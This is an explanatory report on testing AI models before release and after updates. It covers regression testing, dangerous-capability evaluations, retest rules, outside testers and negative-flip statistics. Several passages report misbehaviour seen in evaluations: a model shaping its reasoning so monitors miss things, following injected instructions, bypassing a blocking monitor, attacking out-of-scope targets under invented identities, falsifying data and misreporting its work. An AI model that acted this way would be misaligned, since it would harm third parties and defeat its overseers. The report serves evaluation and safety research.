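# Testing AI Models Before Release and After They Change

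## What changes in an AI model, and what counts as a regression

General-purpose AI models are programs that a developer trains on a very large body of data and then offers for many uses. Most are large language models, which produce text, code and commands to other programs. Before release, the developer runs a set of evaluations, called the test battery, to find out what a model can do, how often it gets things wrong and whether it will help with dangerous requests. The model that people use a few months later often differs slightly from the one the developer tested. The developer may have trained it further or rewritten its instructions. A customer may have adapted it to a narrower job, compressed it to run on cheaper machines, merged it with another model or given it access to a company's files. Any of these changes can invalidate the test results, but repeating every test after every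 change is expensive. How much testing a changed model needs depends first on what has changed.

### What a product's name covers

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude has several parts. The weights are the billions of numbers that training produces. The model uses them and the text so far to compute how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. The system prompt is a standing set of instructions that the provider places before the user's words. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Safety filters, often smaller models called classifiers, check requests and replies and can block them. Serving software sends each request to a machine, runs the arithmetic there and picks each token from the computed probabilities.

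Product names don't correspond one-to-one with sets of weights. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as the same underlying model, with some of the safeguards lifted for Mythos 5. When a question to Fable 5 triggers a safety filter, a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer it.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI brought GPT-6 Luna to the free version of ChatGPT on 7 October 2026, and on 29 October replaced it with a new version, under the same name, meant to give shorter and less flattering answers. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), OpenAI's own safety addendum shows that the second version made more factual errors than the first on all six of the company's measures, though fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model.

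### The kinds of change

Some changes alter the weights. In a *new training run*, the developer builds a model from scratch, usually with more data or a new design, and the result may have little in common with its predecessor except the family name. *Further post-training* starts from an existing model. Post-training is the stage after the first long pass over text, when the developer trains the model on sample answers and on ratings of its output so that it follows instructions and declines some requests. Another round changes the model's manner and which requests it refuses. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. Both developers and customers do it, for instance to make a model draft contracts in a firm's house style. An *adapter* does a similar job by adding a small set of weights and leaving the original ones unchanged, so its owner can attach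 or remove it.

*Merging* combines the weights of two or more models without further training. The simplest method is to average the corresponding weights. *Distillation* trains a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the output of another. One example is GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini, a cheaper voice model listed in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) for July. *Quantisation* stores the weights at lower numerical precision, for example with 4 bits per weight instead of 16. This makes the model cheaper to run but leaves nearly every weight slightly inaccurate.

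None of these changes, including the release of a newer model, is guaranteed to preserve old abilities. *ReCatcher* (2025), which compared models that write Python code, found that merging a coding model with a general-purpose one made the code up to 18% worse in several respects, including logical correctness. It also found that GPT-4o was up to 50% worse than the older GPT-3.5-turbo at handling missing declarations and imports.

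Other changes leave the weights as they are, and the easiest of these to make is a *new system prompt*. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, that capped the length of replies. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had found no regression. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. A lower default for how long the model reasons before it answers had also hurt the product that spring, as had a fault in the scaffold that kept deleting the record of the model's earlier reasoning. These changes did not affect customers who used the models directly through the API, the interface by which other programs call a model.

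A *new tool*, such as a search engine or permission to run code, lets a model do new things and gives it new text to read, some of it written by strangers. Since 30 October 2026, OpenAI has let customers of its agent service replace the whole list of tools in the middle of a session.

A *serving change* changes only the software and hardware that run the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults from August and September of that year, none of which involved any change to the weights. One sent requests to servers set up for much longer texts, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. The third, a compiler bug, sometimes dropped the most probable token from consideration.

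### Snapshots and moving names

A customer who wants stability can ask for a *snapshot*, a named version that the provider promises not to change. The alternative is a name that always points to the newest version, such as OpenAI's "chat-latest". OpenAI moved that name to a new model on 6 August 2026 and again on 7 October 2026, and it recommends other models for products that people depend on.

An older case shows most clearly how customers can be affected when a model name starts pointing to a new version. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, tested successive versions of GPT-3.5 on labelling online comments as toxic or not. Developers who used the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" were switched from the March 2023 snapshot to the June one without any visible sign. Accuracy on 1,000 comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the simplest instruction, but rose from 73.3% to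 77.4% with an instruction that included two worked examples. The same update was therefore a regression for customers using the first instruction and an improvement for those using the second, even though their task was the same.

Pointers and snapshots can have names that look alike. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that "claude-sonnet-4-5" points to the latest dated snapshot, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself a snapshot. Anthropic keeps a snapshot's weights fixed, but the request router, the safety classifiers and the software that picks tokens may all change. The company says such updates are the most likely cause when a stable model starts to behave differently. A snapshot therefore fixes the largest part of what the customer uses, but only until the provider retires it.

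### Regression testing in ordinary software

Programmers call it a *regression* when a change makes a program worse at something it did acceptably before, and *regression testing* means rerunning earlier tests to find such losses. *Analyzing Regression Test Selection Techniques* (Rothermel and Harrold, 1996) describes a test as an identifier, an input and the output that the specification requires for that input. For example, a payroll program given 40 hours at 20 dollars an hour must return 800. The *oracle* is whatever determines whether an output is right, which in this example is the stored number. Tests accumulate into a suite over the years, and programmers can run the whole suite after each change, which Rothermel and Harrold call the retest-all approach.

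Rerunning every test on a large program may take too long. *Regression test selection* saves time by tracing which parts of the code have changed and rerunning only the tests that reach them. To see why this is safe, let P be the old program, P′ the new one, and S(t) the specified output for a test t. Suppose the old program passed the test, so P(t) = S(t), and the new specification still requires the same output. If the new program fails, then P′(t) differs from S(t) and therefore from P(t). But a program that executes the same statements on the same input, with everything else held constant, gives the same output. The failing test must therefore run through new or modified code, or have previously run through code that has since been deleted. Programmers can skip tests that do neither, because those tests cannot expose a new fault.

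Identifying exactly the tests that exercise a change is intractable in general, so practical methods select a few extra tests. *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection*, also by Rothermel and Harrold, gives algorithms that compare the control flow graphs of the old and new programs (maps of the order in which their statements can run). Under stated conditions, the algorithms provably keep every old test that could expose a fault. The method is worthwhile only when selecting tests takes less effort than running the ones it leaves out.

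### Why the method does not carry over to a language model

That argument has premises, and a language model breaks nearly all of them.

Tracing which tests touch a change works well in a payroll program, where the code for overtime is separate from the code for printing addresses and a change to one leaves the other alone. A language model has no such division that anyone can identify. The calculation behind each token runs through most of the network, so any weight may affect any output. Some models send each token through only some of their weights, but the parts that all tokens share still affect every output. After a round of fine-tuning, every test therefore touches the change, and a safe selection method would select the whole suite. A new system prompt has the same effect, since the model reads it before every request. Tracing still works for the scaffold, which is ordinary code,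 but there it finds ordinary faults. The Claude Code fault that deleted earlier reasoning got past code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and users noticed that the model seemed forgetful.

Regression testing also assumes that everything else stays constant. Rothermel and Harrold listed nondeterminism among the difficulties in 1996, when it was a minor problem for most programs. With language models it is normal, because the serving software draws each token partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved, and at zero the software should always take the most likely token. Ma and colleagues point to earlier work that found variation even at zero, and some providers no longer offer the setting. OpenAI, for example, accepts no custom temperature for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model as of September 2026. If a model passes a test nine times in ten, running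 the test once before an update and once after it will show a pass followed by a failure 9% of the time, even if the update did nothing. A suite of 1,000 such tests would report about 90 false regressions. For this reason, *AgentAssay* (2026), a proposal for testing AI agents, defines a regression as a statistically significant fall in quality. Establishing one requires repeated runs, which cost money.

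The hardest problem is the oracle, meaning the way a tester decides whether an output is correct. For most of what people ask of a language model, nobody has written down the right answer, and often there are many, as with a letter of complaint. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, trace the difficulty to how such software is made. Programmers write the rules of an ordinary program, but a learning system derives its rules from data, so a specification would have to cover the data and the training as well as the code. In practice, testers check for particular failures. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen test suite that runs again whenever the model, the prompt templates or the underlying documents change. It looks for new factual errors, weaker refusals or leaks of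 sensitive data without requiring identical text. This is sensible, but it finds only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to write a check for.

The old version also failed some tests, although the safety argument requires it to have passed them all. Models get some items wrong before an update and different ones wrong after it. An item that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong is called a *negative flip*, and these can occur even when the overall score improves. In ordinary software, one newly failing test normally means a bug. Ma and colleagues think that standard is unworkable for language models and that the overall score is too coarse. They would count a regression when the score on a group of related items falls by more than a set threshold, though different users will choose different groups and thresholds. A slight change of format that no human reader would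 notice can also stop another program from reading the output, a fault that *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists among the effects of model updates.

Users' complaints alone are a poor substitute for the missing oracle. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* reports on a preprint by Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng, who studied more than 1.2 million votes on Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The researchers conclude that people had come to expect more. The serving software may also have changed, but to explain the trend it would have had to get steadily worse across many providers. But in both of Anthropic's incidents the complaining users were right, and the company's evaluations at first failed to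 show what they had noticed.

Developers can still keep old tests and rerun them on language models, but they can no longer prove that most of those tests can safely be skipped. Even with test results, deciding whether an update counts as a regression takes judgement. The GPT-6 Luna update, for example, made answers shorter, as intended, but it was less factually accurate than the version from three weeks earlier and more accurate than the August model.

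There are four competing views on what to do about this. The first is that a changed model is in effect a new model, so its developer should test all of it before release. The second is that the developer should run the old and new versions on the same material and look for what got worse. People who know how auditors certify software services propose certifying models the same way, with checks on how the provider manages changes. Finally, some researchers doubt that tests before release can settle whether a model is safe, and would not base the decision on them.

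## The case for testing every new model as a whole before release

Supporters of the first view treat a changed model as a new one. Since nobody can trace which behaviours a round of training will affect, they hold that only a full set of tests on the finished model justifies a release. They can accept that most updates turn out fine, but they argue that a developer learns which ones did by testing them.

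Testing only the intended improvements in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would have missed an ability that the company did not want. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, came out with the model on 3 September. One test concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which OpenAI's software monitors for signs of misbehaviour. Testers told the model to write this reasoning in an odd way, for example in alternating capital and small letters. In passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not want this ability because a model that can shape its reasoning may also be able to keep incriminating things out of it. The company had seen the ability grow during reinforcement learning (training by reward) and was still looking for the cause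 when it released the model.

Results also do not carry over reliably between models of one family. On 22 September OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had the same types of data and training as Astra. In one test, a model working on a browsing task finds a message board with instructions to act improperly, such as disclosing private information. Astra and Luna never followed the instructions, but GPT-6 Sol did in 11% of the samples in which it found the board. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra scored 1.3 points higher on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, while GPT-6 Sol scored 3.8 points lower. OpenAI connects the drop with much shorter answers.

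### Dangerous capabilities, and why testers lower the safeguards

OpenAI bases its battery of tests on its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each field a model can reach a High or a Critical level, which determines the safeguards it needs. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if it can help an expert create a new one or carry out the whole process without a human.

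For the High level OpenAI uses four sets of questions about laboratory work and compares the model with human experts.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how, 60 questions | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
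| Errors in unpublished protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

On the know-how test, Astra's raw score is well below the threshold, but only because the model declined so many questions. Testers can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have answered. They need to know because a user may find a *jailbreak*, a prompt that tricks the model into giving help it should refuse, and a thief who has the weights can train the refusals away. To decide how strong the safeguards must be, the developer also needs to know what the model could do without them. Counting refusals as correct gives a cautious upper estimate. By that count, Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treats it as High.

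Testers can also switch off the filters around the model, or test a *helpful-only* version, which the developer has trained to comply with requests that the public version refuses. OpenAI used a helpful-only version of Astra for the Critical tests in biology, which required predictions about unpublished experiments. It scored 0.45 on predicting which bat coronaviruses would enter which mammals' cells, and the public model scored 0.42, both below the threshold of 0.75. Removing refusals does not always raise a score. On a protein test, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the public one scored 0.40. A helpful-only version is also a different model from the one on sale, so OpenAI reports the better result of the two.

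Lowering the safeguards also carries risks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran an exercise in which models had to break into simulated networks. It disabled the cyber classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol to measure the model's underlying ability, and it gave the models live internet access to download tools. The models had permission to attack only the simulated networks. In August 2026, OpenAI reported 19 incidents, two of them involving its own model.

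In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Ordinary benchmarks could no longer show whether Astra met this definition. It got full marks on ExploitBench, which covers 41 known flaws in a browser component, but OpenAI suspects that it relied partly on memory. In one task, the model failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different one and used that instead. On flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, it succeeded 31.5% of the time.

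OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a browser and the core of an operating system in a laboratory, and supervised it without giving hints. After 29 hours, the model had a working attack on a browser build that lacked some protections. After another 12 hours, it had one that worked on the official release. It developed a working attack on the operating system in less than 12 hours. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

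Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found a similar improvement but a lower limit on what Astra could do. On Irregular's hardest suite, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and had no success against fully hardened targets. The two assessments may differ because OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 helper agents at its highest reasoning setting. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* still concludes that attackers with the model could endanger real systems.

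### Safeguards, alignment and the decision

OpenAI also tested the safeguards. It replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, which is regression testing in the ordinary sense, and reports "no material regressions on the historical jailbreaks evaluated". It also used automated attackers to search for new jailbreaks, found some that elicited help with writing exploits, and added countermeasures. One measured part of this search used an estimated 200,000 hours of GPU time, not counting the attacking models. Four private firms also tried to break the safeguards, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

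Tighter safeguards also block some legitimate work, so the test battery includes harmless requests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the share of harmless requests that got through fell from 99% to 95.3%.

Alignment tests measure what a model does when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. OpenAI built several after Astra's training ended, so that the model could not have trained on them. In one, a second model blocks a command as unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In another, Astra continued despite a warning, such as an access error, in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for its predecessor. In simulated office work with ambiguous instructions, the rate of unauthorised purchases, leaks and similar outcomes fell from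 18.8% to 3.4%.

OpenAI also ran Astra on records of its employees' past coding tasks, a method called deployment simulation, and counted about half as many serious flags as for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often, and its chain of thought contained less evidence for the monitoring software to use than its predecessor's did.

The results then go to OpenAI's staff, who write an internal report on the safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. This process involves judgement as well as thresholds. OpenAI acknowledged that it had become harder to monitor Astra through its reasoning but released the model anyway, citing alignment tests that showed it was more likely to respect restrictions. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers at first, according to *Path to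 Astra*, which it published shortly before the launch.

*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, rejects part of that reasoning. It argues that the card claims more than its evidence supports, and that some of the supposedly better behaviour may be a warning sign. OpenAI has partly conceded this. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, states without qualification that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days later, the company added to the full card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A full set of tests is also a large piece of software and, like any other, has faults. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's medical scores after finding that it had misconfigured the test. It also retired one biology test, partly because unfinished versions of the model could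 work out the number of right answers from the name of a variable.

### Which changes set off a new round

Taken literally, this view would require a developer to repeat all its tests after every change. The large developers do not promise to do that. Their safety policies contain *retest triggers*, which are rules for which changes require them to test again.

Anthropic once had the most exact rule. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a full assessment when a model had used four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) of the last model assessed, or after six months of accumulated progress in post-training. Anyone inside the company could check whether these thresholds had been met, but they were only a stand-in for risk. A new tool or a short round of fine-tuning could add risk while using almost no compute. Anthropic rewrote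 the policy in February 2026 to rely on periodic Risk Reports instead.

Google DeepMind made a similar change. The 2024 version of its Frontier Safety Framework called for evaluation after a sixfold increase in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning progress. The 2025 versions call instead for regular evaluation of the most capable models, and of any model that shows an exceptional jump in ability.

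The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every new frontier model, but it covers an incremental update or a distilled model only if the change brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability. It also applies when new conditions of use, such as letting customers fine-tune a model, make earlier reports out of date. But nobody can recognise an unexpected gain without testing for it, so OpenAI first runs automated tests that need fewer resources and uses the results to decide whether the more resource-intensive tests are necessary.

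OpenAI ran the High tests in biology on both of Astra's smaller relatives, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It then ran the Critical tests on GPT-6 Sol, but said that "Separate Critical capability testing was not required for GPT-6 Luna" because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every High test. When OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, on 29 September, it repeated selected alignment tests, attacked the agents with malicious emails and wrote new tests for long-running work. For the rest, it relied on its existing results for Astra.

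The shortcut for Luna is reasonable for dangerous abilities, because a model that does worse than its predecessor on basic laboratory questions probably can't design a new pathogen. But a weaker model may still refuse harmful requests less often or make more mistakes. OpenAI ran the refusal tests on both models. On cyber requests drawn from real chats, GPT-6 Sol's safety score was 0.957, against 0.983 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Luna's was 0.951, against 0.986 for the previous Luna. A trigger based only on capability gains would not have prompted those tests.

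### Government testers

A company that tests its own product has an interest in the result, so supporters of full testing usually want a government body involved too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally that the country should not have to accept high-stakes AI out of trust in institutions when it could ask for verifiable evidence.

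In the United States this is the job of a small centre in the Commerce Department, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI security. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order required agencies to write a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing or clearance. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that in early August the White House finalised a framework for testing models' hacking abilities. It had not published the text when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*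 appeared in September, so outsiders could not tell what a model had to do to pass or whether an updated model had to be tested again.

The centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, which carries an Associated Press story, reports that the centre has no permanent head, is losing staff and has a budget of 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has stopped publishing its findings on models, and members of Congress began asking why in August. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), citing two anonymous former officials, adds that the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to suit the industry, while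 others expect the connection to bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

The US administration also asked American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with Britain's AISI before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays an 11 October Telegraph report that the administration had withdrawn the request. Neither the companies nor the president's representatives had confirmed this when the article appeared. The episode shows that pre-release testing by a foreign government depends on permission that can be lost within weeks.

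On 16 October CAISSI and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, one is to carry out a structured risk assessment before any training run, evaluation or deployment, and to begin only when leadership is satisfied. The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced on 10 November, would go furthest. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency access before a first release and before deployment after substantial modifications. The agency would have 30 days, which it could extend once by another 30. Josh Gottheimer, the congressman behind the bill, argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government.

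### Two results from September 2026

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor model it had already built. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was better in some respects but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". She also faulted how it reported its work to users. ETV Bharat reported her statement in *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026).

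This is the best recent evidence that running the full set of tests can stop a release. Its name and purpose suggest 6.1 was a modest update, and a developer that relied on Astra's results from a few weeks earlier would have released it. OpenAI also gave something up by holding the model back, which makes this evidence more credible than a report that every test went well. Jain referred to a bar, but OpenAI set no public pass marks for alignment in the Astra card, so outsiders cannot check the decision or tell how far 6.1 fell short or how narrowly Astra had passed.

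The other result, released the same day, came from a new alignment test that AISI had devised for Astra, based on real cases in which models attacked public software projects. The model gets a difficult hacking exercise in a simulated environment, where earlier attempts have failed and the internet appears to be open by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went after targets outside the exercise. It wrote malicious code for other people's projects and invented identities to win the trust of their developers. When the rules forbade internet use more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs.

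OpenAI printed those findings in the card, but without figures for earlier models. AISI's own study supplied the comparison 25 days after the release began. ETV Bharat reports that Astra launched unprompted attacks significantly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives rates of 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The 29.2% must come from a different set of runs than the 60 in 499, which is about 12%.

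OpenAI's own tests had given the opposite result. In one of them, the company hid a second, easier target in the environment of a nearly impossible hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked this decoy in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never touched it. Both organisations were looking for models that attack things outside their assignment when the assignment proves too hard, but AISI used a test that OpenAI lacked, and its results reversed the ranking. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on decoys of this kind, though its training does penalise cheating in general. AISI notes that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, and does not yet know how much that affected its behaviour.

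### The time outside testers get

If outside tests can change the assessment of a model this much, the time testers have matters. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the durations that developers and testers have disclosed. An AI model did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so single entries may be wrong. Many releases have no disclosed duration. The last row comes from the Astra card.

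| Model | Outside tester | Disclosed time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of testing, with access 4 weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | access 7 days before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
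| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | one week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

METR and Apollo Research are independent organisations that study what models can do unsupervised and whether they deceive people. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of this kind, and of the models in the table, only GPT-5 comes close to that.

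The testers say that the shortage of time limits their conclusions. Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo does not treat Astra's low rates as substantial evidence either way, because it had so little time to test and Astra so often showed awareness of being tested. Apollo also declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, because the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop. AISI could not finish its tests of whether Astra evades monitoring when it works as an agent.

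Limited access is a separate problem from limited time. Apollo could read Astra's chain of thought but not GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 as its baseline for some measurements. AISI found that up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing on long cyber tasks. Outside testers also tend to receive a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model saved during development. Apollo's was "near-final". This is a problem for the view that only tests of the finished model count.

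Parts of the developers' reply are sound. OpenAI points out that its outside firms return for one launch after another, so they know the policies and improve their attacks each time. Unlike ordinary attackers, they can see which layer of the safeguards blocked them, and the company's own testers can also read the model's reasoning. Testing continues after release, with a team ready to fix any weaknesses found. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support.

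This argument is fairly persuasive for jailbreaks, because a developer can often block a new one soon after someone reports it, and privileged access makes each day of searching more productive. It is much less persuasive for alignment, because testers have to invent new situations and a failure may be a real attack on somebody's computers. Fast development makes the problem harder. The LessWrong critic writes that GPT-6.1 can be trained largely within a week. If that is right, the 20 business days in the European code would last about four times as long as the training, and a developer that regularly produced such updates would have the next one ready before outsiders had finished testing the last.

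## The case for testing the change against the previous version

A developer about to release an update still has the version it will replace and that version's test results. Supporters of testing against the previous version would run both on the same material and look for what got worse, mainly because people rely on what a model already does. A firm that uses a language model has written instructions that work with it and built software around the format of its replies, and its staff have learned which answers to check. If an update corrects one answer and makes another wrong, the average score stays the same, but the firm has lost an answer it relied on, while the corrected answer is one it had stopped asking for.

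An update can do a lot of damage even when the model has not clearly become less able. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites a study in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested GPT-4 on programming problems in March and June 2023. The share of replies that would run unedited fell from 52% to 10%, partly because the June version put extra formatting marks before and after its code.

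In medicine and finance, an update may also have legal consequences. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* points out that a supplier's update to a model can change how an approved product behaves even though the product's maker has not touched the code. If the change is big enough, the maker may have to reassess the product or notify a regulator. Chishti and colleagues add that the model developer's own tests cannot anticipate the losses an update may cause, because each customer has different requirements. The developer has never seen the customer's instructions or the software that processes the model's replies.

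### Negative flips

The term *negative flip* comes from image recognition. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong, Kundu and colleagues (2021) judged an update by its negative flip rate, the share of all test items that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The same year, Xie, Lai, Xiong and colleagues applied the measure to language in *Regression Bugs Are in Your Model!* and found negative flips throughout GLUE, a standard collection of language tests.

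Suppose that a test has 1,000 items, of which the old version gets 800 right and the new one 830.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

The score rose by 30 because 80 items flipped from wrong to right and 50 flipped from right to wrong. Nobody can work this out from the two scores alone, because they would be the same with any number of right-to-wrong flips from 0 to 170.

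The scores alone also make it harder to tell whether the improvement is real. Someone who has only the totals must treat them as results from two separate groups of items. The standard error of the difference is then √(2 × 0.815 × 0.185 / 1,000), or about 0.0174, where 0.815 is the average of the two scores. The difference of 0.03 is about 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the new version's lead could be luck.

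A test that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947 uses the flips instead. It leaves out the 750 items that both versions got right and the 120 that both got wrong, since those items can't show which version is better. If neither version were better, each of the 130 flips would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's statistic measures how far the flips depart from an even split:

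(80 − 50)² / (80 + 50) = 900 / 130 ≈ 6.9

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and a value as high as 6.9 less than 1% of the time, so the improvement is very probably real.

Pairing the answers reveals the difference because the two versions mostly get the same items wrong. Two models with unrelated errors and scores of 80% and 83% would disagree on about 302 items in 1,000, but these two disagree on 130. The unpaired comparison in effect measures the gain of 30 against the random variation that 302 disagreements would produce, and 30² / 302 is about 3.0, the square of 1.7. McNemar's test measures the same gain against the variation from the 130 disagreements that occurred.

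The new version does better on average, but it gets wrong 50 of the 800 questions the old version got right, or one in sixteen, and a customer who depends on those 50 is worse off. Some of the 50 may be chance failures that would have occurred without any update. A tester can check this by running the old version twice. If it fails on 40 questions in the second run that it got right in the first, chance could account for most of the 50.

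In experiments with the GPT-3.5 family, Ma and colleagues found that 10.9% of individual answers overall went from right to wrong in an update. Chance did not explain most of these changes, since in 63.8% of them the model gave the same label in all 20 repeated runs. Even an update that clearly improved accuracy introduced new errors. With their most detailed instructions, accuracy on 1,000 online comments rose from 86.1% to 93.8% in one update, but 1.8% of the previously correct answers, or about 15 comments, became wrong. The models date from 2022 and 2023, so the rates may differ today.

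### Groups of items and versions of the instructions

With so many flips, a rule that blocked any update with a negative flip would block nearly every update. Ma and colleagues therefore set their threshold for groups of related items, which they call *slices*.

They demonstrate this on 174 discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the sample but 90% of the regressions. Within the toxic group, attacks on somebody's code made up 21.6% of the discussions and 33.3% of the regressions. Severe toxicity was also overrepresented among the regressions. This would matter to a company using the model as a moderator, because the updates did the most harm to its ability to catch the worst material.

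These slices are small. There were only 74 toxic discussions, and about 16 of them attacked code, so a few different answers could change the conclusion. The slices were also possible only because earlier researchers had labelled each discussion with its cause and target. Many test sets have no such labels, and a tester who divides them by guesswork may miss the group that got worse.

The prompts matter as much as the test items. Ma and colleagues tested five models with four prompts and counted each of the ten pairings of an older model with a newer one as an update. In 55% of the updates, some prompts did better and others did worse. On the general online comments, a prompt with a detailed explanation of toxicity worked best for the four older models. With the newest model, it scored 8.7 points lower than a short prompt with two examples.

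For this reason they want testers to record both the prompt version and the model version. Otherwise, a team can't tell whether a drop in performance came from the provider's update or from a colleague's edit to the prompt. Testing several prompts also shows whether rewriting the instructions would recover the lost performance, which usually takes less work than looking for another model.

### Changes to the input that should not matter

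Scoring a slice still requires someone to write down the right answers, but *metamorphic testing* requires fewer of them. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then checks whether the output is as predicted. A spam message that offers a free iPhone should still be classified as spam if it offers a free smartphone instead. A favourable film review should become unfavourable if the tester inserts "not" in the right place. Each such rule is called a metamorphic relation, and it partly replaces the missing oracle, or source of right answers.

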